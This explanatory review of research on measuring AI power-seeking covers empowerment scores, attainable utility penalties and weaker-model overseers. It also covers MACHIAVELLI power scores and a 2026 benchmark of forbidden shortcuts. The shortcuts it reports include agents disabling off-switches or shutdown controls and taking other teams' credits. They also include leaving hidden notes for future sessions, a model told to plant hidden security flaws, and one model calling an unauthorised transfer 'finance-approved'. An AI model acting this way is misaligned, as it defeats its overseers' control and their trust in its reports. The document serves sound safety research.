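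Mutual information also doesn't measure whether an agent gets what it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a human with two possible goals who attains whichever one she pursues 90% of the time. An observer who watches the outcome learns 0.9 bits, on average, about which goal she was pursuing. If someone rewires the controls so that each attempt produces the other outcome, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but she never attains her goal. To find out whether a task rewards power, a researcher would need to hold the agent and the task fixed and change only the agent's access.

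### Which actions score highest

EELMA can also score single actions. Song and colleagues tested this on logging in, which gives an agent access to pages it could not otherwise use. They altered the shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before starting its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

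| Action | Number of cases | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Correct password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Wrong username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Wrong password | 265 | −0.152 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant between correct and wrong passwords, but not between correct and wrong usernames. Song and colleagues conclude that the method could help detect agents gaining administrator rights or entering restricted areas, without a list of such actions prepared beforehand. The ranking is only partly encouraging, though, because correct usernames scored highest even though a username gives no access without the right password.

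The formula can also give a high score to a single action that leaves the agent with fewer options. An action's score measures how much the future that follows it differs from the agent's usual future from that state. Suppose nine times out of ten, the office robot picks up the master key and then goes to B or C, and the tenth time it enters room A directly. Counting only the states after the action, picking up the key scores log₂(10/9), or 0.15 bits, and entering A scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Yet the key gives the robot a choice of three rooms, while entering A leaves it with no choices. An agent that very rarely shut itself down would likewise get a high score for doing so.

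High-scoring actions are therefore turning points where an agent may gain or lose power. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. To separate gains from losses, a monitor would have to compare what the agent could achieve before and after the action.

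## What do penalties on changing attainable utility measure?

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the highest return it could expect if it pursued that goal from its current state. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares what an agent could achieve on each of a set of goals after taking an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing. It then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, and the larger the change, the larger the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed the method in *Conservative Agency* (2019) for developers who may have given an agent the wrong reward function. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before they notice the mistake, correcting the reward function won't repair the equipment. But a robot that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

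The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner's original blog post on the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, explains that an agent has a large impact if it uses up resources that other goals would need or if it gains power. Painting cars pink has a low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a high one, because the agent can't do much else afterwards.

### Calculating the penalty

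The developer first chooses some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which serve only to measure what the agent could achieve. Qᵢ(s, a) is the return under Rᵢ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for Rᵢ. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

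where R is the task's own reward and λ is the penalty weight. Dividing by the scale, which must be positive, means that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100 makes no difference. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how far the designer suspects that R is wrong. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats it as the odds that the designers will correct the agent later.

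Suppose the office robot is in the corridor without the master key and can now also wait. Three auxiliary reward functions each give a reward of 1 for entering one of the three rooms, and γ is 0.9. If the robot waits, it needs two more steps to enter room B, so its attainable utility for B is 0.9², or 0.81.

| Action | Q for room A | Q for room B | Q for room C | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
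| Wait | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the key | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Enter room A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.72 | 0.68 |

The penalty for entering room A is almost ten times the penalty for picking up the key, mostly because the robot can never reach the other two rooms afterwards. The penalty for picking up the key is small because a robot that waits can still pick it up on the next step. If a caretaker were about to take the key away for good, waiting would leave the robot with no way into B or C, and the penalty for picking up the key would be 1.8. The key opens the same doors in both cases, so the penalty measures what the action changes rather than how much power the key gives.

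### Choosing the comparison

The developer also has to decide what to compare each action with. One option is the starting state, but the penalty would then include changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Another is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues show that this can lead a robot to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a change at every step after the rescue.

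At each step, AUP avoids both problems by comparing the effects of acting and doing nothing from the current state. The robot receives a penalty for the rescue only once, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

A penalty on losses alone would not penalise an agent for hiding to avoid being switched off, because the agent can achieve more while running than while off. This is a reason to penalise gains too, even though developers don't usually mind if an agent gets better at the right goal.

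### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small environments in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell in four of them and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. In each environment, the agent could also cause a side effect that the reward function ignored. By default, the researchers used a discount rate of 0.996, a penalty weight of 0.67 and 30 auxiliary reward functions, which gave each state a random value between 0 and 1.

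| Environment | Side effect to avoid | Agent without a penalty | AUP, comparing one step | AUP, looking nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a human | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
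| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In Options, five random auxiliary functions were enough. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They take the result as evidence that these abilities are correlated, as when a crate wedged in a corner gets in the way of many goals at once.

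Correction is the only one of the five in which the side effect gives the agent power over its own future. Unless the agent disables its off-switch within two steps, it shuts down before it can reach the goal. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running. If the agent disables the switch at once, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the default discount rate. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so its expected total is 249. The penalty is the difference between these totals, which is 1. If the penalty instead compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 250.

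Looking further ahead fixes this. The agent uses a model of the environment to simulate disabling the switch and then doing nothing until step nine, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent is running at the end of the first simulation and off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. With this change, the agent left the switch alone and was shut down. An otherwise identical agent that was penalized only for decreases in attainable utility disabled the switch.

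### One auxiliary goal in a larger world

The gridworlds have only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells, but nothing for leaving green patterns intact. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

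The researchers used a single auxiliary reward function because random rewards for every state would have taken far too long to learn here. They let an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The penalty was the average change in these values, without the scale term. During training, λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

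The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard training algorithm that here used only the task's reward.

| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

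One arbitrary goal was enough, which is surprising, and Turner and colleagues don't fully understand why. They suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the damage. But agents with four or eight auxiliary functions did worse than agents with one, which doesn't follow from this explanation. An auxiliary reward made from a random mixture of pixels also did poorly on most tasks, though it cut side effects by 48% on the task where new cells appear at random.

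The side-effect score counts green cells, so these results are evidence that AUP protects things the reward function leaves out. Nobody measured the agent's power in SafeLife, so the results don't show whether the penalty tracks it.

### Does lost reward reveal a need for power?

As the penalty weight λ rises, an agent becomes less willing to change what it can achieve. It should then lose more of its task reward on tasks that require power than on tasks that don't, so the loss might show how much each task depends on gaining power. This use of λ is an extrapolation that neither AUP study proposes or tests, and their results mostly count against it.

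The main difficulty is that finishing a task can be the most heavily penalised action. In the gridworlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, and it can't collect any auxiliary reward after that. Every Qᵢ therefore drops to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. This happens even in Options, where the agent needs no additional power to reach the goal. In Correction, where the agent must first disable its off-switch, the version that compares only one step also fails to finish when λ exceeds 1. A researcher who raised λ and watched that agent's reward would therefore see both tasks fail at the same point.

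Looking ahead helps at lower penalty weights. At λ = 0.67, the agent that looks nine steps ahead reaches the goal in Options and gives it up in Correction, so it loses reward only on the task that depends on power. This comparison covers only two tasks, and it works only below the weight at which the agent stops finishing any task.

In the office example, the weight at which the robot stops delivering is a poor measure of the gain from power, even though finishing doesn't erase everything. With the three auxiliary functions above, the robot stops delivering to room B, which requires the key, when λ reaches about 1.28. It stops delivering to room A, which doesn't require the key, at about 1.47. The gain from power is 0.9 for B and 0 for A, but the two weights differ by only 13%, because most of the penalty in both cases is for shutting itself in a room. If either room accepts the parcel, with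 a reward of 0.6 in A and 1 in B, the robot never switches to A as λ rises. It keeps using the key until λ reaches 1.28 and then stops working.

In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights. On two of the tasks, the penalty increased the reward. A gain from power can't be negative, so something else must have caused the increase. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn faster. For trained agents, a difference in reward therefore depends on both what the task requires and how well the training went.

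### Counting only gains

A measure of how much a task rewards power should ignore the options an agent gives up. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* considers three ways of treating a change in attainable utility: counting its absolute size, counting only decreases, or counting gains as positive and losses as negative. Turner regards the choice as more a matter of judgment than of science. The thesis proves that the average absolute change is at least as large as the change in the average. A penalty on absolute change therefore applies to any action that raises or lowers POWER (average optimal value over many goals, suitably scaled), but it can also apply to an action that leaves POWER unchanged.

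Suppose the robot holds a key to room B and can swap it at any time for a key to room C. Swapping reduces its attainable utility for B by 0.09 and raises it for C by 0.09. AUP gives this swap a penalty of 0.18, the same as for picking up the master key, although the robot's average attainable utility hasn't changed.

A penalty can count only gains by adding up the increases in attainable utility and ignoring the decreases. But it would then also penalize ordinary progress on a task. Entering room A now instead of one step later raises the attainable utility for A from 0.9 to 1, so a high enough penalty weight would stop even a delivery that needs no power. The penalty would also count the swap as a gain.

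The other way is to add up the changes with their signs and treat a negative total as zero, since a negative penalty would reward the robot for shutting itself in a room. Entering a room then has no penalty, because the robot loses more options than it gains. Swapping keys also has no penalty, but picking up the master key still has one of 0.18, or 0.07 after scaling.

| Parcel accepted in | Gain from power | Weight at which AUP stops the delivery | Weight at which the gains-only robot leaves the key | Return it then loses |
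|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.47 | It never takes the key | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.28 | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| A (0.6) or B (1) | 0.3 | 1.28 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

The last column now equals the gain from power in every row, because a large enough weight effectively bans any action that improves the robot's average prospects. The developer no longer has to list the power-gaining actions by hand. The ban would also cover asking a colleague to unlock room B, since that improves the robot's average prospects.

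The weight at which the robot gives up the key equals the return it gains from the key divided by the key's penalty, so it measures something closer to return per unit of power. At a discount rate of 0.99, this weight would be about 148 instead of 12.6, because delay matters so little to a farsighted robot that the key's penalty almost vanishes. The gain from power would rise only from 0.9 to 0.99. Comparing these weights between tasks would therefore be misleading unless the tasks shared the same discount rate and auxiliary functions.

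A total ban also blocks useful movement in larger environments. An agent in a dead end improves its average prospects by walking to a junction, so a very high weight would keep it in the dead end whatever its task. A researcher would have to look for a range of weights that let the agent move about but stop it from acquiring anything important. Such a range probably exists for disabling an off-switch, but it may not exist for access that the agent could obtain at any time, since obtaining it barely changes the agent's POWER.

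Counting only gains would make AUP worse at its original purpose, limiting side effects, since an agent could break vases without penalty. The gains-only version is better suited to measuring tasks in simulation than to controlling a deployed agent.

### Weaker models as overseers

All these versions require the best achievable return for each auxiliary goal, which nobody can calculate for an agent that writes software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from overseers, which can be any source of scores, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check. For each proposed action, the method measures how far each overseer's score for that action is from its score for a cautious default action, and adds up these differences. The agent takes the action with the highest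 U − λΔ, where U is its own rating of the action and Δ is the total difference.

They also stop choosing λ by hand. The developer sets a target α for the average rate of harm, and after each action the program updates the weight by the rule

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm the action caused, from 0 to 1, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action.

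If the default action is always harmless and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, there is a weight λ̄ above which the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over the first t + 1 actions is then at most α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1), where λ₀ is the starting weight. The second term approaches zero as t grows. The guarantee covers only the average, so it offers little protection against a rare catastrophe. The program also needs a measure of how much harm each action did.

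The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each problem, using 9–12, 5–8 or 1–4 rounds of work with its tools. The fix that took the least work was the default. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the fix that took the most work. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

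| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least work | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most work | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of planted flaws close to the target but considerably reduced the share of problems solved. The overseers were looking for suspicious code, not for signs that the agent had acquired anything, so this reduction doesn't measure a gain from power. Comparing the first and last rows comes closer to measuring one. More rounds of work are a resource, and having them raised the share of problems solved by 17 percentage points, though the planted flaws may have affected that figure.

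Overman and Bayati also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for ethical violations. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed violations on 21.5% of steps and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. Always choosing the action with the fewest violations reduced the reward to 35.0. The drop from 54.0 to 35.0 shows how much this agent's score depended on breaking ethical rules, some of which have nothing to do with power.

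Like the gains-only robot's 12.6, the weight λ̄ is the largest ratio, over all situations, between the utility an action adds and the penalty it incurs. If the overseers scored how much money or access an action would give the agent, the ratio would be the most utility an action could add per unit of power, on the overseers' chosen scale. But Overman and Bayati show that the weight needed for safety also rises when overseers have trouble telling harmful actions from the default. A high weight could therefore mean that power is very useful for the task, or only that the overseers are bad at recognising it.

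## What do power scores in text-based games show?

MACHIAVELLI, published by Alexander Pan and colleagues in 2023, is a set of 134 text-based games that records how much power a player uses as well as how many points the player earns. Overman and Bayati tested their overseers on it. Each game is a story divided into scenes, and in many scenes the player picks the next action from a list. Players earn points and unlock achievements by reaching particular scenes. The scenes come with labels for what the player's actions do, so a researcher can get a power score without solving the game or inventing other goals.

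### How the score works

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and applies it to ten of the games. It defines power as an agent's ability to influence the state of the world, and the labels cover four kinds of power. Physical power is the physical impact of the player's actions, and economic power is their effect on money. Social influence depends on how many other characters the player influences and how strongly. The fourth kind is influence on characters' well-being.

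A playthrough's power is the sum of all four kinds over all its scenes. For an agent with policy π, the score averages this sum over k playthroughs:

Power(π) = (1/k) Σᵢ (E_physical + E_money + E_well-being + E_social),

where each E is the total for one kind of power in playthrough i. Mujtaba and colleagues then rescale the result so that a player who chooses at random scores 100. If random playthroughs of a game average 50 units of power and a trained agent's playthroughs average 80, the agent scores 160. They express points as a percentage of all the points available in the game.

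The sum arbitrarily treats one unit of money as equal to one unit of social influence. A more important difference is that the labels record the influence a player exerts, whereas POWER and empowerment measure what the player could do. A player who becomes king and then stays idle for the rest of the story adds almost nothing to the total, even though the king could raise an army at any moment, while a clerk who interferes in other people's affairs adds to it in every scene. The score therefore measures how much power an agent takes and uses. Measuring how much that power helps requires comparing agents that play the same games with different amounts of it.

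### Ten games, with and without restraint

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of the ten games for 50,000 steps, with the game's points as its only reward. They compared two ways of restraining the agents.

One is a training penalty that Pan and colleagues had designed. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks each action. If it flags the action as immoral, harmful to others' well-being or power-seeking, the training algorithm subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's estimate of the action's value.

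The other leaves the reward-trained agent unchanged and steers it during play. At each scene, the program blends two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a),

where P_agent favours actions that the agent expects to earn points and P_classifier favours actions without some unwanted attribute, such as killing or gaining money. Suppose the agent would bribe a guard with a probability of 90% and the classifier's figure for the bribe is 10%. At a weight α of 0.5, the steered agent offers the bribe half the time, and at 0.2, it does so 74% of the time. Mujtaba and colleagues steered against one attribute at a time, so the steered figures below are averages over several agents.

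| Player | Points | Achievements | Total power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 6.69 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.67 | 14.04 | 163.67 | 162.05 |
| Trained with a penalty | 27.65 | 13.54 | 106.31 | 105.70 |
| Steered, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 8.4 | 96.4 | 100.1 |
| Steered, weight 1 | 11.9 | 6.5 | 87.9 | 94.7 |

The agent trained only for points used 63.67 units more power than random play. The penalty removed 57.36 of those units, or 90%. It also lowered the agent's score by 2.02 points, about 7% of the score or 11% of the agent's lead over the random player. Most of the additional power was therefore excess power, at least if 93% of the score is enough.

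The agents steered at full weight earned about as many points as the random player while using 12% less power. Even the random player therefore used some power that its score didn't require, so random play isn't a natural zero point for this calculation.

### Two prices for restraint

Steering appears to show the opposite. At a weight of 0.5, it removed slightly more power than the penalty did, but it lowered the score by 14 points, almost half. The score fell by 0.21 points per unit of power removed, compared with 0.035 for the penalty. The difference could partly be because the last few units of power contribute most to the score. But at a weight of 0.2, the steered agents had a total power of 103.1, close to the penalised agent's 106.31, and still scored only 19.2 points.

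Unlike a steered agent, an agent that trains with the penalty can learn a different plan. For example, a story might let a player get past a guard with either a bribe or a letter that has to be collected several scenes earlier. An agent that trains with the penalty can learn to collect the letter. A steered agent has already learned a plan that relies on the bribe, so when the classifier steers it away from bribing the guard, it has no letter and may miss everything past that point.

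Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the reward-trained agent the other way, towards more power or more violations. Their results show how much of the lost score comes from disrupting the agent's plans.

| Weight | Points, steered away | Power, steered away | Points, steered towards | Power, steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 | 19.3 | 108.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 98.9 | 17.1 | 111.1 |
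| 0.6 | 14.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 112.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 89.9 | 14.4 | 112.9 |

Steering towards power *reduced* power, from 163.67 to between 108.8 and 112.9, and lost nearly as many points as steering away from it. So most of the fall in both columns is not due to restraint. If the agent draws its actions from the blend, then at a weight of 0.2 roughly one choice in five follows the classifier, which has no information about how to win the game. Over 50 choices, the classifier would interrupt the agent's play about ten times, whether it steers towards power or away from it.

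Comparing agents steered away from power and violations with agents steered towards them gives a better estimate of how many points agents lose through restraint. At a weight of 0.8, the agents steered away had 23 fewer units of power and scored 1.4 fewer points, a difference of 0.06 points per unit of power. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the difference is between 0.03 and 0.04 points per unit, about the same as for the training penalty. These agents play only a little better than random, though, and power might matter more to a competent player.

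The classifiers also raise many false alarms. They detect 85–89% of the actions that involve each kind of power, but such actions are rare. Based on Mujtaba and colleagues' accuracy figures, only about 30% of the actions flagged for economic power involve it, and only about 11% of those flagged for physical power do. A steered agent therefore passes up many harmless actions, some of which would have earned points.

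### Why each price is only an upper limit

Let the minimum loss be the smallest number of points that any player would have to give up, starting from 29.67, to keep its total power down to a given level. An agent that earns 27.65 points with a power of 106.31 shows that the minimum loss at that level is at most 2.02 points, apart from sampling error. A better player might lose less, so later results could lower this limit, but they can't raise it. The agents steered at a weight of 0.2 show that the minimum loss for getting down to 103.1 is at most about 10.5 points. This is consistent with the first result, because steering gives only a loose limit, while the penalty gives a tight one.

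Steering loses more points than necessary, which can be shown without training a new agent. Suppose a player chooses at random before each game, using the penalised agent 46% of the time and an agent steered at full weight 54% of the time. The player's power averages 96.4, the same as an agent steered at a weight of 0.5, but its points average about 19 instead of 15.6.

The 2.02-point loss is still an upper limit on what an agent loses by avoiding power, even though the penalty also covers immoral and harmful actions. An agent that must avoid both harm and power has fewer options than one that must avoid only power, so it can't lose fewer points. But nobody knows which part of the penalty reduced the agents' power. The labels overlap, since a fight counts towards both physical power and physical harm, and Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents with lower power scores also tended to kill,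 injure and steal less. A penalty on violence alone might have produced much of the same reduction.

The gain from power compares the best possible play with and without power-gaining actions, so it can exceed the upper limit on the points the reward-trained agent gives up by avoiding power. That agent may be far from the best possible player. If a stronger player could earn 50 points by seizing the throne, and no player could earn more than 28 without power-gaining actions, the gain from power would be at least 22 points, even though this agent gave up almost none.

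The benchmark may allow a more direct calculation. The games are fixed graphs of scenes with labelled actions, so a search program could look for the highest score attainable under each limit on total power. In games where each scene captures everything that affects later scenes, including the player's money and reputation, this would show exactly how much score a player must give up to stay within each limit. The result would not depend on how well anyone trained an agent.

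### More scenes, more power

Because the power score is a sum, it also rises when a playthrough lasts longer. If a trained agent survives 160 scenes, a random player dies after 100, and both use the same power per scene, the trained agent scores 160 to the random player's 100. Harm scores have the same problem. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 25 text adventures from the 1980s, recommends dividing total harm by the number of steps when playthroughs differ in length.

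The ten-game results look like an effect of how long the agent played. The reward-trained agent exceeded random play by 64% in total power, 62% in ethical violations and 77% in harm to others' well-being, and it trespassed almost twice as much. If it had learned to seek power in particular, its power would probably have risen more than the other measures. Mujtaba and colleagues mention that some agents repeat loops of scenes, which changes how long they play and how many points they earn. If the penalised agent spent less time in loops, some of the 90% reduction may have come from less repetition. The power would still have been unnecessary, but the reward-trained agent would have acquired it by playing longer rather than by choosing more ambitious actions.

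The results also vary widely between games. The reward-trained agent's score for physical power averaged 173 over the ten games, with a standard deviation of 193. The standard error of the average is therefore about 61, and the excess of 73 over random play is only 1.2 standard errors. Results for the other three kinds of power are similar. A few games with very high scores may account for most of the excess, and the 90% figure is best read as a result about those games.

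The results could also differ in games with fewer temptations to behave unethically, or in longer games, where an early advantage has more time to help. To cover many kinds of unethical behaviour, Mujtaba and colleagues chose games in which the most common violations occur often. They also left out two of the 30 test games because each had over 2,000 scenes.

### Stories have authors

The writers of these games decide whether gaining power is rewarded. A writer can let a tyrant prosper or have the tyrant's guards revolt in the last chapter. Writers of choice-based stories also have a reason to make several routes succeed, because a story in which only the ruthless option works offers little real choice. This convention may partly explain why players lose little by showing restraint. However, Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes in which every option involved an ethical violation, and achievements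 that required one. Neither finding carries over easily to a cloud server or a company's accounts, where nobody arranged for a harmless route to exist.

Players can also choose only from a list of actions, so they can't gain power in a way the game's writer didn't think of. An agent with real tools might find such a way.

The labels are judgements about what a passage of fiction describes. Mujtaba and colleagues say the labels they used for scoring combine the annotations of a group of experts. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect*, a 2026 blog post by a programmer who rewrote the benchmark's software, explains that a language model annotated the games and that its annotations correlated well with human labels. Annotators may agree that a character has been promoted without being able to tell how much the promotion will help ten scenes later. A label for one scene can therefore record that a character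 exercised power, but not whether doing so brought a later benefit.

### Language models as players

Mujtaba and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. It earned 12.84 points with a power of 100.96, barely distinguishable from the random player. When they told it to be altruistic, honest and not power-hungry, its social influence fell from 98.6 to 83.8, but its total power only fell to 99.35. We can learn very little from these results about whether the games reward power, because the model played too poorly to show how much power a player needs to score well.

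More capable models might use more power simply because they get further in the games. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found some sign that more capable chat models of the time did use more power, with a correlation of −0.46 between a model's general capability and its safety on the power score. However, the benchmark's scores varied little between models.

Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI*, a page for the rewritten version of the benchmark, lists more recent results from June 2026 runs on all 30 test games. All scores are scaled so that a random player gets 100, and the game score measures achievements unlocked.

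| Model | Game score | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 134.4 | 98.99 | 92.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 121.8 | 101.09 | 93.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6 | 94.40 | 94.95 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 unlocked about a third more achievements than the random player without using more power. This again suggests that a player can do better in these games without more power, but only up to a point. On the ten games above, the reward-trained agent unlocked 2.1 times as many achievements as the random player, and the penalised agent unlocked twice as many as the random player. The language models may have shown little power-seeking because they were still weak players.

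The testing method probably contributed to that weakness. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* reports that each prompt shows the model only the current scene, without the game's history. A model that accepts a bribe in one scene may not know about the money in the next. Gaining power for later use requires planning across several scenes, which a model without memory can hardly do. The program also replaces any unusable answer with a random choice, which pulls a model's scores towards 100. According to the post, Haiku often started thinking aloud when told to reply only with a number.

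Each model played each game once, so differences of one or two units from 100 mean little. The models are also no longer the latest, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the day after the tests.

Other recent uses of MACHIAVELLI don't isolate power. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes an index that ranks frontier models by risk and includes MACHIAVELLI as one of its six tests. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on MACHIAVELLI than one trained on the usual data with the same amount of compute. The researchers treat the benchmark as a test of the trade-off between reward and harmful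 behaviour, so the improvement could have come from less lying or killing with no change in power.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests, including MACHIAVELLI. The rank correlation between pairs of tests averaged only 0.11. A low power score in these stories is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in a different kind of test.

Comparing two modern models that play equally well can still give a useful upper limit on how much power a given amount of progress requires. Phan and colleagues give an example with harm instead of power. In their games, a model types its own commands for up to 500 steps and can read the whole history. Without hints, Grok 4 completed 31.2% of the average game and o3 completed 30.9%, but their harm scores were 30.4 and 18.7. Over a third of Grok 4's harm was therefore unnecessary for that amount of progress.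 When both models received the games' official hint booklets, o3's progress rose to 60.4% while its harm score fell slightly, to 17.2. Grok 4 reached 61.4% with a harm score of 31.4. The same comparison would work for power, without any penalty, steering or retraining.

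## What do tests on simulated computer work show?

Unlike a player of a text-based game, an agent at a computer terminal types its own commands, so it can gain access, money or running time in ways that nobody listed in advance. Two benchmarks from 2026 give language models realistic jobs on simulated computer systems and record how often they take power or break rules. These rates measure how inclined the models are to do these things. They are evidence about how much a task rewards gaining power only where the researchers changed that reward and kept everything else the same.

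### Seven jobs, each with a shortcut

For *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven tasks that a remote office assistant might do. Each has an official route, set out in policy documents, and a shortcut.

| Job | Official route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a token ledger through an audit | Reconcile the accounts and run the official check | Transfer tokens into a restricted reserve |
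| Cover a cloud-computing shortfall | Scale services and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use an account with higher privileges |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Pause if maintenance gets in the way | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost control ends it | Export a copy and request an extension | Disable the shutdown controls |
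| Finish analyses before a machine's retirement | Request an extension and submit officially | Tamper with the controls to keep the machine on |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

Most of these shortcuts give the agent credits, a better account or freedom from interruption. Others, such as getting the audit to pass, are closer to ordinary cheating, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that some may not strictly count as instrumentally convergent.

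The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files, logs and tools. When the agent stops, a program inspects the system and records separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut. The agent's account of its work doesn't affect the score. This matters because in one run Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

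### One change at a time

Each job comes in eight variants, most of which differ from the baseline in one way. Ten models each attempted every variant of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant.

| Variant | Conditions | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shortcut useful but forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| B | As A, but someone is watching the agent | 6 | 2.9% |
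| C | As A, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| D | As A, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| E | As D, but with existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| F | As A, but the rules permit the shortcut | 17 | 8.1% |
| G | As F, but the shortcut is useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| H | As A, but with the official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

(The paper gives the counts for A and H. The rest follow from the differences it reports between variants and from the total.)

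The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. This rate depends on the mix of variants, so comparisons between variants are more informative. With the same models and jobs, the rate would have been 0.5% if the benchmark had used only variant G and 17.6% if it had used only variant H.

### When the official route is blocked

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. To compare this with the change in payoff, suppose an agent's return is 1 if it finishes the job and 0 otherwise. In the seven variants with an open official route, the models finished 98.9% of the jobs, and the official route succeeded 95.7% of the time. An agent that could not take the shortcut would therefore lose very little, so the gain from power is close to zero. In variant H, the official route never succeeds, so if the shortcut finishes the job, the gain is 100%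 of the best return.

So the payoff may have risen from almost nothing to the maximum, while the share of runs in which the models took the shortcut rose from 1.9% to 17.6% in variant H. Anyone who estimated the payoff from that share would conclude that these jobs reward power only weakly.

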